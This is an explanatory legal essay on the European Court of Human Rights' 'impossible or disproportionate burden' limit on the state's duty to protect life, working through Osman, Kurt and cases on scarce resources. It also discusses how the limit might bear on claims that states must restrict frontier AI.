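# The "impossible or disproportionate burden" limit on a state's duty to protect life, and its bearing on restrictions on frontier AI

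## What is the "impossible or disproportionate burden" limit?

The "impossible or disproportionate burden" limit is a rule of European human rights law that restricts how much a state must do to keep people alive. The European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty among European states, obliges each of them to protect the lives of people within its jurisdiction. The European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints against those states, interprets this duty as covering dangers created by private people as well as killings by officials. Under the limit, a state does not break the treaty by omitting a precaution that was impossible for its authorities or would have burdened them disproportionately. The wording comes from the Court's judgment in *Case of Osman v. the United Kingdom* (1998), which concerned the London police, and the Court still uses it.

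### Duties to act

Article 2 of the Convention opens with the sentence "Everyone's right to life shall be protected by law." It goes on to forbid intentional killing, with a few narrow exceptions. This ban is a negative obligation, meaning that the state must refrain from doing something. A positive obligation requires the state to act to protect a right. A government can breach a positive obligation by doing nothing while one citizen kills another or while a badly run plant explodes.

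The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2025), a summary of the case law by the Court's staff lawyers (its Registry), divides the positive obligation in two. The framework duty is the duty to have laws, licensing, supervision and enforcement that protect life in general, such as a law against murder backed by police and courts, or a permit system for guns. The operational duty is the duty to take specific protective steps when the authorities know, or ought to know, of a particular threat to life, such as a cellmate who is likely to attack a prisoner. Both duties reach well beyond crime. The Court has heard Article 2 cases about hospitals, trains, building sites, playgrounds and deep-sea diving.

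A "real and immediate risk" to life triggers the operational duty. In 1998 the Court did not specify a probability or a number of days for that phrase. It came closer to a definition in a 2024 climate case against Switzerland, when it explained the near-identical phrase "real and imminent" as a serious, genuine and sufficiently ascertainable threat that is close to the applicant in substance and in time.

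Positive obligations are also less strict than negative ones. Police officers may use lethal force only when it is "absolutely necessary". When the complaint is that they failed to protect somebody, the European Court of Human Rights asks whether they did what one could reasonably expect of them. In *Ribcheva and Others v. Bulgaria* (2021), about an officer who died in a planned operation against a dangerous man, the Court accepted that the authorities had made mistakes in planning and execution but still judged their precautions reasonable. The Court said in *Kurt v. Austria* (2021) that the duty is one of means and not of result, so a death does not prove a breach.

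### The Osman case

In 1986 the headmaster of Homerton House School in London noticed that a teacher, Paul Paget-Lewis, had become attached to Ahmet Osman, a pupil in his early teens. By the spring of 1987 Paget-Lewis had given Ahmet money, photographed him, followed Ahmet's friend Leslie Green home and changed his own surname to Osman. Obscene graffiti about the two boys appeared around the school, and somebody stole their files from the office. The headmaster and the police met five times between 3 March and 4 May. A psychiatrist for the education authority reported "personality problems" but no illness. The authority suspended Paget-Lewis in June, then reprimanded him in August and let him teach at other schools.

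Meanwhile someone threw a brick through the Osmans' window, damaged their car's tyres and windscreen, and jammed their front door with superglue. On 7 December Paget-Lewis drove into a van carrying Leslie Green and, according to the van's driver, said that in a few months he would be "doing life". A week later he told education officials that he blamed the deputy head, Mr Perkins, for his troubles and would see him at home. Police officers went to arrest Paget-Lewis on 17 December on suspicion of criminal damage, but he was out. They put his name on the national police computer in January but took no other steps to trace him. That month he stole a shotgun and sawed off the barrels. On 7 March 1988 he shot and killed Ahmet's father, Ali, and wounded Ahmet. He then drove to Mr Perkins's house, where he wounded Mr Perkins and killed his son. He told the officers who arrested him that he had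 given them "all the warning signs".

Ahmet and his mother sued the police for negligence, but the Court of Appeal struck out the claim before trial under a rule that shielded the police from such claims over how they investigate and suppress crime. No British court therefore established the full facts. The Strasbourg judges had to work from documents, a hearing and the findings of the European Commission of Human Rights, which at that time examined complaints before the Court did.

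### Paragraph 116

The British government conceded that Article 2 could require the police to protect one person from another. It wanted to limit the duty to cases where the authorities had taken responsibility for the victim's safety and had then failed through "gross dereliction or wilful disregard". The European Court of Human Rights held in paragraph 116 of its judgment that judges must not read the duty so broadly that it places "an impossible or disproportionate burden" on the authorities. As a result, not every alleged danger to life obliges the authorities to act.

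The Court gave three reasons. Policing a modern society is difficult. Human conduct is unpredictable, so officers who hear of a threat often cannot tell whether the person will carry it out. And the police have to choose among priorities with limited resources. All three reasons are about police work, and the Court wrote them for the operational duty. The Court's paragraph does not address the cost of legislation or of regulating an industry.

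The Court added "another relevant consideration" only after these: the police must respect due process and the rights of the people they investigate, including the right to liberty in Article 5 and the right to private life and the home in Article 8. Later discussions often conflate this with the burden limit, but the limit protects the authorities from excessive demands, whereas this consideration protects suspects and would apply even if the police had unlimited money.

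The rest of paragraph 116 turns the limit into a test. An applicant must show that a third party's crimes posed a real and immediate risk to a particular person's life, and that the authorities knew this or ought to have known it. The applicant must also show that the authorities did not take steps within their powers that could reasonably have been expected to avert the danger. The Court refused the government's demand for gross negligence, because so rigid a standard would not give people practical and effective protection. The authorities must therefore do all that could reasonably be expected of them. The Court later applied the same principles where nobody could have identified the victim in advance, for instance when a prisoner on leave commits murder.

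On that test the Osmans lost by seventeen votes to three. The Court went through the history stage by stage:

- By May 1987 the police knew of the school's worries, but nobody had suggested that Ahmet's life was in danger, and treating the matter as one for the school was not unreasonable.
- A psychiatrist had interviewed Paget-Lewis three times and seen no mental illness or propensity to violence. The Court thought it unreasonable to expect the police to have seen more.
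- None of the vandalism threatened life, and no evidence tied Paget-Lewis to it, although the detective on the case wrote that there was "no doubt in everybody's mind" about who was behind it.
- His threats were cryptic and seemed to point at Mr Perkins or Leslie Green, not at the Osmans.

The applicants said the police had missed chances to search his home, detain him under the Mental Health Act, and hunt for him more actively after he disappeared. The Court replied that no one could say these steps would have removed the threat. It added that officers who lacked the required grounds for suspicion could not be faulted for respecting the presumption of innocence.

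In this part of the judgment, the judges did not consider how many officers or how much money it would have taken to watch the Osmans' house. The family lost because of what the police knew, the likely effect of the measures they had not taken, and the suspect's rights. The burden limit mattered earlier, when the court set out the test. Osman is therefore strong authority that the limit exists, but it gives little guidance on how heavy a burden has to be before it excuses a state.

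The result was also open to dispute on the facts. The Commission had found no breach by only ten votes to seven. In the Court, Judge De Meyer, joined by two colleagues, wrote that the police had known for months about the obsession and the harassment and "should have taken Mr Paget-Lewis into custody before it was too late". He pointed out that the British government's representative had told the Court, in another case that year, that preventing crime is much more desirable than awaiting it. He disagreed with the majority about what the police knew, but raised no objection to the burden limit.

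### Two words

The Court defined neither "impossible" nor "disproportionate" in 1998, and lawyers tend to recite the phrase whole. The two adjectives do different jobs.

The word "impossible" limits the duty to what the authorities can do. This idea, that ought implies can, is much older than human rights law. A measure may be physically impossible, as when officers cannot find the man they want to arrest, or legally impossible, because the authorities lack the power to take it. The Osman test accounts for legal impossibility by requiring only measures within the authorities' powers. Lack of legal power is a good defence for a constable but a weaker one for the state as a whole, because its parliament decides what powers constables have.

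A burden is "disproportionate" when the state could take a measure, but the protection gained would not justify the resources needed, so the duty does not require it. Suppose that a police force hears each year from a thousand families in roughly the Osmans' position, and that one of those cases will end in a killing. Keeping one officer outside one house at all times takes 8,760 hours a year, or about five full-time posts. Any force could do that for one family. Guarding all thousand would take about five thousand officers, nearly all of them protecting people whom nobody was going to attack. If the police could tell which family was in danger, they would need only about five officers, which is why the unpredictability of human conduct and the scarcity of resources belong together in the Court's reasoning.

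The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide sur l'article 2 de la Convention* (2026) uses the phrase "un fardeau insupportable ou excessif", an unbearable or excessive burden. A burden can be unbearable without being impossible, so the French wording gives governments slightly more room. It is unclear in both languages whether the burden should be measured against the danger to the person who complains, the other uses of the same money and staff, or both. The Court's mention of "priorities and resources" points towards the other uses, but a duty to prevent a death must surely take some account of how likely the death is and how many people might die.

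The legal scholar Munaretto (2024), in *Fundamental Rights and Limited Possibilities*, separates the same two ideas using German law. In the 1970s the German Federal Constitutional Court held that applicants to overcrowded universities could claim a place only subject to the "proviso of the possible". That proviso excuses the state from what is factually unfeasible and leaves the legislature to decide what is politically worth providing. Munaretto matches the Osman test with factual feasibility, because the European Court of Human Rights usually looks at one police force or local body and asks whether it could have acted differently with what it had. He places the political choice in the latitude that the Court gives to governments. His account describes most of the cases well but fits the formula less well, since deciding whether a burden is "disproportionate" already involves judging what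 is worth doing.

### Margin of appreciation and fair balance

That latitude is called the margin of appreciation. The Court leaves this room for judgment to national authorities on the view that they know local needs better and answer to voters. The margin governs how closely the judges check a national decision, whereas the burden limit governs what the duty demands in the first place. Munaretto shows that the margin grows "even wider" when the issue is how to allocate limited state resources. In such cases the Court mentions the fair balance between the individual's interests and the community's but seldom weighs them itself. It steps in when a choice is "manifestly without reasonable foundation". His examples include pension cuts, costly medical treatment and road maintenance, none of which involved a threat from a killer. But in *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), an Article 2 case about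 an industrial disaster, the Court traced the burden limit itself to the wide margin that states enjoy in difficult social and technical fields.

Osman also shows that such arguments do not automatically decide a case. The government defended the rule that had blocked the family's negligence claim partly by arguing that lawsuits would divert officers from fighting crime. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that aim and acknowledged that the state had a margin of appreciation, but held unanimously that a blanket immunity was disproportionate and breached the family's right of access to a court. It awarded the mother and son £10,000 each. The British courts could legitimately consider police time, but they had to weigh it against the gravity of the harm and the strength of the particular claim.

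### Why the limit matters for frontier AI

No court is known to have ruled on whether the right to life obliges a state to restrict frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Anyone who brings such a claim in Strasbourg will soon face the Osman formula, but on very different facts. The precautions at issue in Osman were a search, an arrest, a stay in hospital and closer surveillance of one man. Effective restrictions on frontier AI might mean licences that keep some models off the market, caps on the computing power a developer may use, or a halt to certain training runs. These could cost far more than any police measure in the case law, and companies, their workers and their customers would bear much of the cost. A government with the developers on its own territory could hardly call such measures impossible, since it already licenses medicines and power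 stations. It would have to argue that the burden was disproportionate.

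## Where in the legal test does the limit operate?

The burden limit is a rule for interpreting the duty to protect life, so it helps determine what counts as a breach. It is more than an excuse for governments to plead after an applicant has proved one. It can affect four of the court's decisions: whether the state owed a duty, what its authorities should have known, which measures were reasonable, and how closely to check the state's own view of these matters.

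### Whether a duty exists

The framework duty applies at all times and covers any activity, public or private, that may put life at risk. A government can therefore argue that cost limits what the duty requires, but not that it removes the duty. *Positive Obligations under the European Convention on Human Rights* (Stoyanova 2023) explains that the authorities need not have known that a particular person was in danger. It is enough that they knew or should have known of a general problem and that the applicant was one of the people it harmed.

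Osman linked the burden limit to the operational duty's threshold, which requires a real and immediate risk. Stoyanova adds that it would be unreasonable to expect a state to take special measures to protect an indeterminate group of people. Even when nobody could have identified the victim in advance, the danger must be real and immediate.

The threshold therefore already accounts for some of the burden. A police force that ignores a vague threat need not show what a guard would have cost, since it had no operational duty to provide one. Complaints about a state's laws, licences and inspections face no such threshold, so the court has to consider burden later, when it asks which laws and inspections could reasonably be expected.

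### What the authorities should have known

A state can know things only through the people who work for it. When judges say that a state "ought to have known" of a danger, they are comparing what its officials did with what a diligent state would have done. Stoyanova points out that the phrase can mean three things, which the Court has not kept apart:

- Scientists could have foreseen the danger at the time, whether or not any official had read their work. This may be the most demanding reading for a state, and it is hard to apply when the evidence was inconclusive.
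- The authorities would have found out if they had done their job. In *D.P. and J.C. v. the United Kingdom* (2002), a local authority did not know that a stepfather was sexually abusing the applicants. The Court asked whether it would have known after reasonable enquiries.
- The authorities already had the information in front of them and should have drawn the right conclusion. This reading is the easiest on the state.

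Stoyanova argues that "ought to have known" involves a judgment about what can reasonably be asked of the state. A court cannot say what officials would have discovered without deciding how hard they should have looked, and looking takes staff and money. If the court avoids that question and counts only what officials had on file, the state benefits from its own failure to look.

She bases these obligations on preventing known or knowable harm, because a breach depends on what the state knew or should have known. The precautionary principle requires more, since under it scientific uncertainty does not justify postponing measures against serious harm.

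*Kurt v. Austria* partly settled how hard officials must look for a risk to life. In June 2010 Ms Kurt told the Austrian police that her husband had beaten her. They barred him from the family's flat and her parents' flat for fourteen days, and he seems to have complied. In January 2011 a court convicted him of injuring her and making dangerous threats. On 22 May 2012 she filed for divorce and reported that he had raped and choked her and had threatened her daily for two months. She also said he sometimes slapped their two children, who confirmed it. That day the police issued a new barring order, questioned him and took his keys, and the prosecutor opened criminal proceedings. Three days later he went to the children's school, fatally shot his eight-year-old son and then shot himself. Ms Kurt argued that the authorities should have detained him pending trial.

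The case reached the Grand Chamber, the seventeen-judge panel that hears the Court's most important cases. The Registry summarised the judgment in the European Court of Human Rights' *Information Note on the Court's case-law* (2021). The judges held that assessing the risk is an integral part of the operational duty, so a court must examine the quality of both the assessment and the protection. In domestic violence cases the assessment has to be "autonomous, proactive and comprehensive". Officials may not rely only on the victim's own view of the danger. They must collect information themselves and take account of research on how such violence escalates, even after a barring order. The reminder that the authorities must not face an impossible or disproportionate burden comes directly after this requirement. There, the limit restricts how much officials have to find out and infer, before the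 question of how they should respond arises.

The European Court of Human Rights' *Overview of the Court's case-law 2021* (2022), written by the Court's lawyers, describes the judgment as consolidating the operational duty "both generally" and for domestic violence. The link between assessment and protection should therefore apply in other fields, though detailed requirements such as training in the dynamics of abusive relationships may not.

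Assessing a risk usually costs far less than guarding against it. The police force in the earlier example hears each year from a thousand threatened families, one of whom will suffer a killing. If a careful assessment takes two hours, the force would spend 2,000 hours a year on assessments, a little more than one full-time post. If the assessments narrowed the thousand families down to twenty, including the one in real danger, guarding them around the clock would take about a hundred officers instead of five thousand. Real assessments are less reliable than this and will sometimes miss the family in danger. Still, a force that assessed nobody could hardly argue that guarding a thousand families was too expensive, because assessing them would have avoided most of the expense.

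Austria won Kurt v Austria by ten votes to seven because of what the authorities could have foreseen, not because protective measures would have been too burdensome. The majority noted that on the day of the report the police had questioned everyone directly involved, photographed Ms Kurt's injuries, checked the earlier orders and searched for registered weapons. The police had not separately assessed the risk to the children, but the majority thought this made no difference because the mother had been the main target and nothing pointed to a danger at the school. It accepted that informing the school would have been desirable in retrospect, but thought the authorities could not have foreseen that this was necessary to prevent a killing. A telephone call to the school would have been a very small burden, but Ms Kurt still lost on this point because the burden of a measure becomes relevant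 only once the authorities should have seen the danger.

In *Kurt v Austria*, all seventeen judges accepted the general principles and split only over how to apply them (Weinberger 2021). Weinberger, who had taken part in an intervention in the case on behalf of an Austrian women's initiative, sides with the minority. The seven dissenters thought that the police had assessed the chance of further violence, as a barring order required, but had not properly assessed the chance of a killing. A standardised assessment might have revealed the husband's gambling, mental health problems and recent suicidal thoughts. The Court acknowledged that most European states already use such tools, so it would be difficult to call them a disproportionate burden. The dissenters also objected that domestic violence is directed at a person, wherever that person is. That seems right, even allowing for hindsight,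 because a father barred from the flat still knows where his children go to school.

### Which measures were reasonable

The European Court of Human Rights said in Kurt that once an assessment reveals a real and immediate risk, the measures have to be "adequate and proportionate to the level of the risk assessed". The burden that the authorities must accept therefore rises with the danger, and no fixed amount of money or number of officers counts as disproportionate. A police force may be right to refuse a guard to a family that has received one ambiguous letter, but not when an attack looks likely. Stoyanova likewise finds across the case law that the more a state knows, and the more predictable and immediate the harm is, the more it has to do.

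Much of the proportionality analysis in Kurt concerns the suspect's rights rather than the state's resources. The Court said that choosing a measure involves weighing the rights at stake and "other relevant constraints". It spelled out the rights, above all the suspect's right to liberty, but left the constraints vague. The majority accepted that the authorities had acted lawfully in not detaining the husband, and it did not base that conclusion on a shortage of cells or officers.

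Kurt also qualifies the defence of legal impossibility, because the Court tied the limits on the authorities' powers to the adequacy of the legal framework. But an applicant has to complain about that framework. Ms Kurt did not challenge Austria's rules on the grounds for detention, so the judges took them as given. They also weighed in the authorities' favour that Austrian law at the time did not provide for informing schools.

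Judging that a state did too little requires some idea of what else it could have done, so Stoyanova puts alternative measures at the centre of reasonableness. There is almost always more than one such measure. The Court leaves the choice to the state, which can satisfy its duty by other means even if it fails to take a step that its own law prescribes. An applicant who identifies one sensible precaution that the authorities missed has therefore not necessarily proved a breach.

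The Court is inconsistent about when it names the missing measure. In *Iliya Petrov v. Bulgaria* (2012), where a boy had suffered an electric shock inside a transformer, it first stated that Bulgaria had to mark high-voltage installations, then asked whether the law provided for regular supervision. In *Đorđević v. Croatia* (2012), where children had harassed a disabled person, it asked whether the authorities had taken "all reasonable steps". Judges can apply the burden limit much more easily when the measure is named first, because they can estimate the cost of putting warning signs on transformers and inspecting them, but not the cost of "all reasonable steps".

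Stoyanova identifies two further gaps. The Court has not said how much more protective the missing measure must be than what the state did, or whether that measure must serve other public interests equally well. Without such rules, the ban on unreasonable burdens is the general limit on what an applicant can demand.

Normally, a measure the state failed to take must have had some prospect of changing the outcome, but weak evidence of this can be enough if the measure would have been a light burden. In *Vilnes and Others v. Norway* (2013), divers who had worked for private companies in the North Sea complained about damage to their health. Norway had let the companies keep their decompression tables, which divers use to plan a safe return to the surface, as business secrets. Experts at the time disagreed about the risks of diving. The Court could say only that openness "might conceivably have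 helped" to end the use of rapid tables sooner, but it still found against Norway. Stoyanova reads the case as one where the reasonableness of the measure made up for thin proof of causation, because ordering companies to disclose their tables would have been nowhere near an unreasonable burden. Another scholar, Lavrysen, rejects the idea that causation and reasonableness are linked in this way. Stoyanova replies that he relies on distinctions from tort law that the Court does not follow.

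Burden hardly features in cases about gaps in the criminal law, where Stoyanova finds that the Court does not apply a test of reasonableness. In *Söderman v. Sweden* (2013) a man had secretly tried to film his stepdaughter naked in the bathroom, which was not a crime in Sweden at the time. The Grand Chamber held that Swedish law had failed to protect her, without discussing what it was reasonable to expect of the state. This may be partly because creating an offence costs little compared with running an inspectorate. The Court limits the duty by requiring criminal law only against sufficiently serious harm. When the complaint concerns other kinds of law, such as the rules on prison leave, judges do consider reasonableness and competing interests.

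### How strictly the Court reviews

The Court often says that the choice of means falls within the state's margin of appreciation. Stoyanova argues that this phrase mixes up two ideas, choice of means and judicial deference. If people live below a reservoir that sometimes floods, the state could clear the river channel, move the houses or install sirens, and the duty to protect life does not prescribe which. Any court, national or international, has to respect that choice. Judicial deference concerns who should decide, and it rests on the distance between an international court and the country concerned. A national judge cannot defer for that reason, although there may be others, such as respect for parliament.

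Deference affects how hard the judges look for a better measure. In *S.H. and Others v. Austria* (2011), a private life case about Austria's restrictions on egg donation, the Court accepted that the legislature could have designed the law differently, but held that the central question was not whether another solution would have struck a fairer balance. On that approach, a government can win even if a more protective measure was available at no extra burden. Stoyanova warns that the public may then read the judgment as an endorsement of the national policy. She argues that light review by the Court does not justify a government's failure to adopt a protective measure at home.

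In right-to-life cases, the Court often does not mention the margin of appreciation. Where it does, Stoyanova takes the term to mean only that a state can comply in several ways. This is hard to reconcile with Öneryıldız, where the Court derived the burden limit from the margin in technically difficult fields, because technical difficulty is a reason to defer to people who understand the field better. Stoyanova herself finds it unclear what the margin adds in that case, which Turkey lost.

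The burden limit is part of the meaning of the duty to protect life, and that duty means the same in a national court as in Strasbourg. A Dutch or British judge should therefore apply the limit, but could disregard it if it were merely a form of deference by an international court. National judges may still examine the government's evidence of burden more closely than the Strasbourg judges would.

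### Who has to prove what

The Court has not explicitly stated who must propose the missing measure. Stoyanova infers from its reasoning that the applicant must first make a plausible case that the state could have done more. In *Hudorovič and Others v. Slovenia* (2020), about Roma communities' access to clean water and sanitation, the Court remarked that the applicants had not explicitly said which measures Slovenia should have adopted. The applicant's list of missing measures can also shape the case. In *Frick v. Switzerland* (2020), a mother identified several failures that had preceded her son's suicide in detention, and the Court concentrated on one, the lack of video surveillance in his cell.

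After that, the state has to explain its conduct. *Nencheva and Others v. Bulgaria* (2013) concerned severely disabled children who died in an institution during the winter. The director of the home and the city's mayor had told senior officials at the social ministry about the dire conditions there. The Court stressed that Bulgaria had not explained why it failed to take any measures. The Court also held missing medical records against the government in a case about a patient's death in Romania. In *Budayeva and Others v. Russia* (2008), which concerned mudslides, it expected the government to say whether it had considered other solutions.

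This division makes sense because the two sides have unequal access to information. The relatives of a dead person can usually name a precaution they wish somebody had taken, but they seldom have the inspection records or the correspondence between ministries. In Öneryıldız the Court observed that public authorities are often the only ones with enough knowledge to establish what caused a disaster.

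The same reasoning ought to govern proof of the burden itself. An applicant can say that the police should have watched the house, but only the police know how many officers were on duty that week and what else they were doing. It would be fair to require the applicant to name the measure and the government to produce figures showing that it was impossible or disproportionate. A government that offers no figures should not be able to rely on the limit. The Court has not made this a general rule. It did not need to in *Osman* and *Kurt*, because both families lost on what the authorities should have known. The question was harder to avoid in *Urgenda*, a Dutch climate case in which the burden fell on a whole economy.

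### A test of its own, or a name for reasonableness?

Stoyanova sees little difference between the burden limit and reasonableness. In various cases the Court refers to excessive burdens, disproportionate burdens, reasonable steps and a fair balance, and it has never explained whether these mean different things. She thinks they all express a similar concern, including about budgets, practical obstacles and the wider consequences of a measure. She also complains that the Court often mentions reasonableness only in passing, which makes it hard to tell how much it affected the decision.

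Osman and Kurt support her view, since in neither case did the Court find that the authorities had failed to take a reasonable measure and then excuse them because of the burden. Such a judgment is hard to imagine, because one cannot reasonably expect authorities to take a measure whose burden on them is out of all proportion to the protection it offers.

The burden limit is best understood as the part of reasonableness that deals with the money, staff and attention a measure would take from the authorities. A measure can also be unreasonable for other reasons. The police could have locked up Paget-Lewis in May 1987 with very little effort, but they would have been wrong to do so because they had no grounds. A warning leaflet may cost almost nothing and still be pointless.

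A court may hear the same argument about cost at several steps of the test. Suppose a police force is short of detectives. The government may argue that the force could not be expected to investigate a threat and so did not know of the danger, that it had nobody to guard the house in any case, and that judges should defer to decisions about staffing. One shortage would then have lowered the standard three times. To avoid this, the judges should ask what the shortage actually prevented. If the force could have made a few inquiries and lacked only the officers for a guard, it should have known of the danger, and the court would still have to ask why nobody warned the family.

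## How far do scarce resources excuse a state?

A police force seldom decides how many detectives it has, because a minister or local council sets its budget. The European Court of Human Rights looks fairly closely at how a force used its officers, but much less closely at the decision about how many it should have. Munaretto uses this difference to sort the case law on scarce resources into two groups.

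### One police force or the whole budget

The first group contains *Osman* and most of the later cases that repeat its formula. The judges take the budget as given and ask what a single body could have done with it. A state can lose such a case even if no extra money was needed, because the body may have used its resources badly. For example, if a police force had two officers free on the night of a murder and sent them to the wrong address, scarcity did not cause the failure.

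In the second group, the applicant is in effect objecting to how a country divides its money between hospitals, schools, roads and other services, and the Court allows the state the "even wider" margin of appreciation.

Munaretto thinks the Court can be stricter in the first group because the cost of the missing measure was limited to the case. He adds that when the Court blamed a legislature, it asked for better rules and organisation and left the overall budget alone. But a judgment about one family also determines what the police owe to every other family in the same position. The cost stays small only because few cases meet the threshold of a real and immediate risk.

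The Court does sometimes require new spending. In *Airey v. Ireland* (1979), it inferred a right to civil legal aid from the right to a fair trial and held that Ireland had violated it (Palmer 2009, *Protecting Socio-Economic Rights Through the European Convention on Human Rights*).

A more serious difficulty is that a shortage in one force often results from a budget decision. Suppose a ministry cuts a force from 500 officers to 300, and a threatened family then gets no guard. If the family sues over the lack of a guard, the government answers that all 300 officers were busy. If it sues over the cut, the government answers that budgets fall within its margin of appreciation. Either answer might be fair by itself, but together they could defeat any claim. Munaretto notes that judges who apply the Osman test need not question how the state allocated its money, so the test does not solve this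 problem. However, the Convention binds the state as a whole, including the police. A court would have good reason to reject the answer that all officers were busy if the ministry knew that the cut would leave people in known danger without protection.

### Health care and roads

Most of the decisions behind the "even wider" margin concern benefits and services. In *Sentges v. the Netherlands* (2003), a man with a muscle-wasting disease wanted public health insurance to pay for a robotic arm. The Court declared his complaint inadmissible because national authorities were in a better position to assess priorities when resources are limited. In *Pentiacova and Others v. Moldova* (2005), kidney patients wanted the state to pay for more of their treatment. The Court called the claim manifestly ill-founded, saying the money "would have to be diverted from other worthy needs". In *O'Reilly and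 Others v. Ireland*, which Munaretto cites for the phrase "even wider", people complained that the public roads in their county were in disrepair.

None of these applicants got the Court to weigh their need against the other uses of the money. The Court did consider proportionality in *McDonald v. the United Kingdom* (2014), where a council had reduced a disabled woman's care at home. It was satisfied that the British courts had balanced the interests adequately, and declined to substitute its own assessment for theirs. Munaretto concludes that the Court presumes such decisions to be reasonable, so the applicant must show an evident imbalance. That is a heavier burden than applicants face in cases like *Nencheva*, where the Court expected Bulgaria to explain why it had done nothing for children it knew to be in danger.

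Palmer is more critical. She argues that the Court uses the "malleable" margin of appreciation so variably that no principled account of what states owe can develop, though she accepts that it must be careful because its member states (47 in 2009) fund health and welfare in very different ways.

Munaretto defends the Court's restraint with an example. A state has ten legitimate needs, each costing one euro, and a budget of ten euros. When the budget falls to nine, it must leave out one need. To rank all ten, a court would have to compare each with every other, which takes 45 comparisons, or 4,950 for a hundred needs. The judge hears only one claimant, while the people who would lose money if that claimant won are not in court. The American legal theorist Lon Fuller, whom Munaretto quotes, compared such disputes to a spider's web, in which a pull on one strand changes the tension in all the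 others.

The arithmetic makes the judge's task look harder than it is. A judge can decide that one need belongs among the nine the state can afford by finding one other need that matters less, without ranking all ten. Munaretto's better argument is that constitutions provide no common scale for comparing needs. This is a serious obstacle when the choice is between dialysis and ambulances, which both save lives, but less serious when it is between dialysis and a theatre.

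The funding cases are an uncertain guide to the duty to protect life. The Court's reasoning about resources in *Sentges*, *Pentiacova* and *McDonald* concerned the right to respect for private life in Article 8, even though the kidney patients' treatment was plainly vital to them. The applicants also wanted the state to pay for something, whereas a duty to license frontier AI developers would require a law and an inspectorate, and most of the cost would probably fall on companies. A judge who upheld such a claim would move little public money, so the spider's web argument would have to rest on effects outside the budget.

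### The proviso of the possible

In the case of the rejected applicants, the German Federal Constitutional Court considered that the right to choose one's occupation might include a right to a university place. The proviso of the possible (*Vorbehalt des Möglichen*) limited any such right to what "the individual may reasonably claim from society". The legislature was primarily responsible for deciding what that was, taking into account other welfare needs and the economy as a whole.

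The applicants could not make the state build more lecture halls, but they could insist on a fair and equal chance of getting an existing place, and on the universities filling all the places they had.

Commentators say the proviso has a "double function" because it covers political choices as well as factual impossibility. The Federal Constitutional Court made the political function explicit when it ruled on the federal law that closed schools during the pandemic. It recognised a right to school education, but said that even without an insurmountable shortage, the proviso lets the legislature decide how much of the available resources to spend on schools, given its other equally important obligations.

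Dieter Grimm, a former judge of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, once suggested that the proviso leads to a proportionality test in reverse, in which judges would ask whether it is reasonable to expect the state to fulfil its protective duty, given other basic rights. This is close to what "disproportionate burden" appears to mean. Munaretto finds, however, that the court avoids such a test in practice. In the schools case, it expressly reserved proportionality for rights against state interference.

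Other courts reason similarly. The Portuguese Constitutional Court uses the proviso by name, and the European Court of Human Rights accepted its use in *Da Silva Carvalho Rico v. Portugal*, a case about a pension cut, but has not adopted the term in its own case law. The Italian Constitutional Court has never used the phrase, but it holds that the state need fulfil costly rights only gradually, as resources allow. In 2015, it ruled that the "contingent financial situation" was not enough by itself to justify suspending automatic increases to certain pensions during Italy's debt crisis, and that the legislature had to justify the suspension in detail. The court upheld a later version of the law. The 2015 ruling is a useful model for the burden limit because a court can require a government to show its figures without deciding how it should spend its money.

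When Munaretto's article appeared in March 2024, a complaint about the German school closures was pending in Strasbourg. The complaint gave the Court a chance to say whether the proviso means the same thing as the Court's own margin of appreciation.

Neither function of the proviso excuses waste. Munaretto applies Pareto efficiency, a test from economics under which denying someone a benefit is unjustifiable if providing it would leave nobody else worse off. A state that has bought vaccine but fails to distribute it in time cannot blame scarcity for leaving people unvaccinated. A state also cannot plead cost when doing nothing costs more. Munaretto's example is *Plyler v. Doe* (1982), in which the United States Supreme Court found that any savings from denying schooling to the children of illegal migrants were "wholly insubstantial" compared with the social costs.

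Scarce resources do not excuse discrimination either, but the remedy may disappoint the person who complains. A state that unfairly denies some people a benefit it gives to others can comply with the ban on discrimination by extending the benefit or by abolishing it for everyone. Munaretto accepts abolition, which lawyers call levelling down, because levelling up would take money from other services. Levelling down suits welfare benefits better than protection from murder. If a police force protected men from death threats but not women, it could hardly satisfy the right to life by withdrawing protection from men too.

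### Where lack of money is no excuse

Prisons are the clearest exception. The European Court of Human Rights has set a minimum living space for each detainee and emphasised that states owe this "regardless of financial or logistical difficulties". A poor country therefore cannot excuse overcrowded prisons by saying that new cells are expensive, even though that may well be true.

The state's control over prisoners helps to explain this strictness. The state has put them where they cannot look for a better room, buy medicine or move away from a violent cellmate. It also decides how many people to lock up. A government without money for cells can release some prisoners or send fewer people to prison, so the minimum is seldom impossible to meet. A police force has no such control over how many people receive death threats. Palmer likewise readily accepts that a state must pay to give people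 in custody timely health care and protection against threats to life. She thinks it is much harder to say what governments owe to people outside such dependency and control, even if they are destitute.

Munaretto's other explanation concerns the form of the duty. It comes from the German legal philosopher Robert Alexy, who divided legal norms into principles and rules. A principle, such as "protect life", requires people to achieve something as far as the facts and the law allow, so scarcity affects how much they must do. A rule, such as a minimum number of square metres per prisoner, sets a definite requirement that is either met or not, and a state can escape it only if compliance is completely impossible.

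The German and Italian courts also exempt certain minimum rights from resource constraints. Germany must guarantee everyone a subsistence minimum. Italy must provide disabled pupils with the teaching, transport and assistance they need, and finance them "in any case". Munaretto reports that critics find the Italian court's minimum rights vague and inconsistent. This is a weakness, because a vague minimum is hard to enforce against a government that says it has met it.

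An English case about home care had a similar structure, although the judges were interpreting a statute on disability services, not a human rights treaty. Gloucestershire County Council had assessed Mr Barry, a disabled man of 79, as needing help with cleaning and laundry, then withdrew the help because it had run short of money. Legal Action Group's *R v Gloucestershire CC ex p Barry* records that three of the five judges in the House of Lords, then the highest British court, allowed councils to consider their resources when deciding what a person needs. But once a council is satisfied that arrangements are necessary, a shortage of resources does not excuse it from making them, according to The Independent's *Resources might be relevant in assessing need for care* (1997).

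The *Barry* rule depends on the assessment that comes first, and a council short of money can assess people as needing less. The prison rule is harder to evade because the judges in Strasbourg set the minimum themselves. No comparable numerical minimum exists for protection against killers or industrial accidents. A legislature could supply one, for example by requiring an inspection every year, and an Italian court would then hold the state to it regardless of its budget. The Strasbourg court would be less strict, because a state that fails to take a step its own law requires may still have protected life adequately by other means.

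### How British judges count resources

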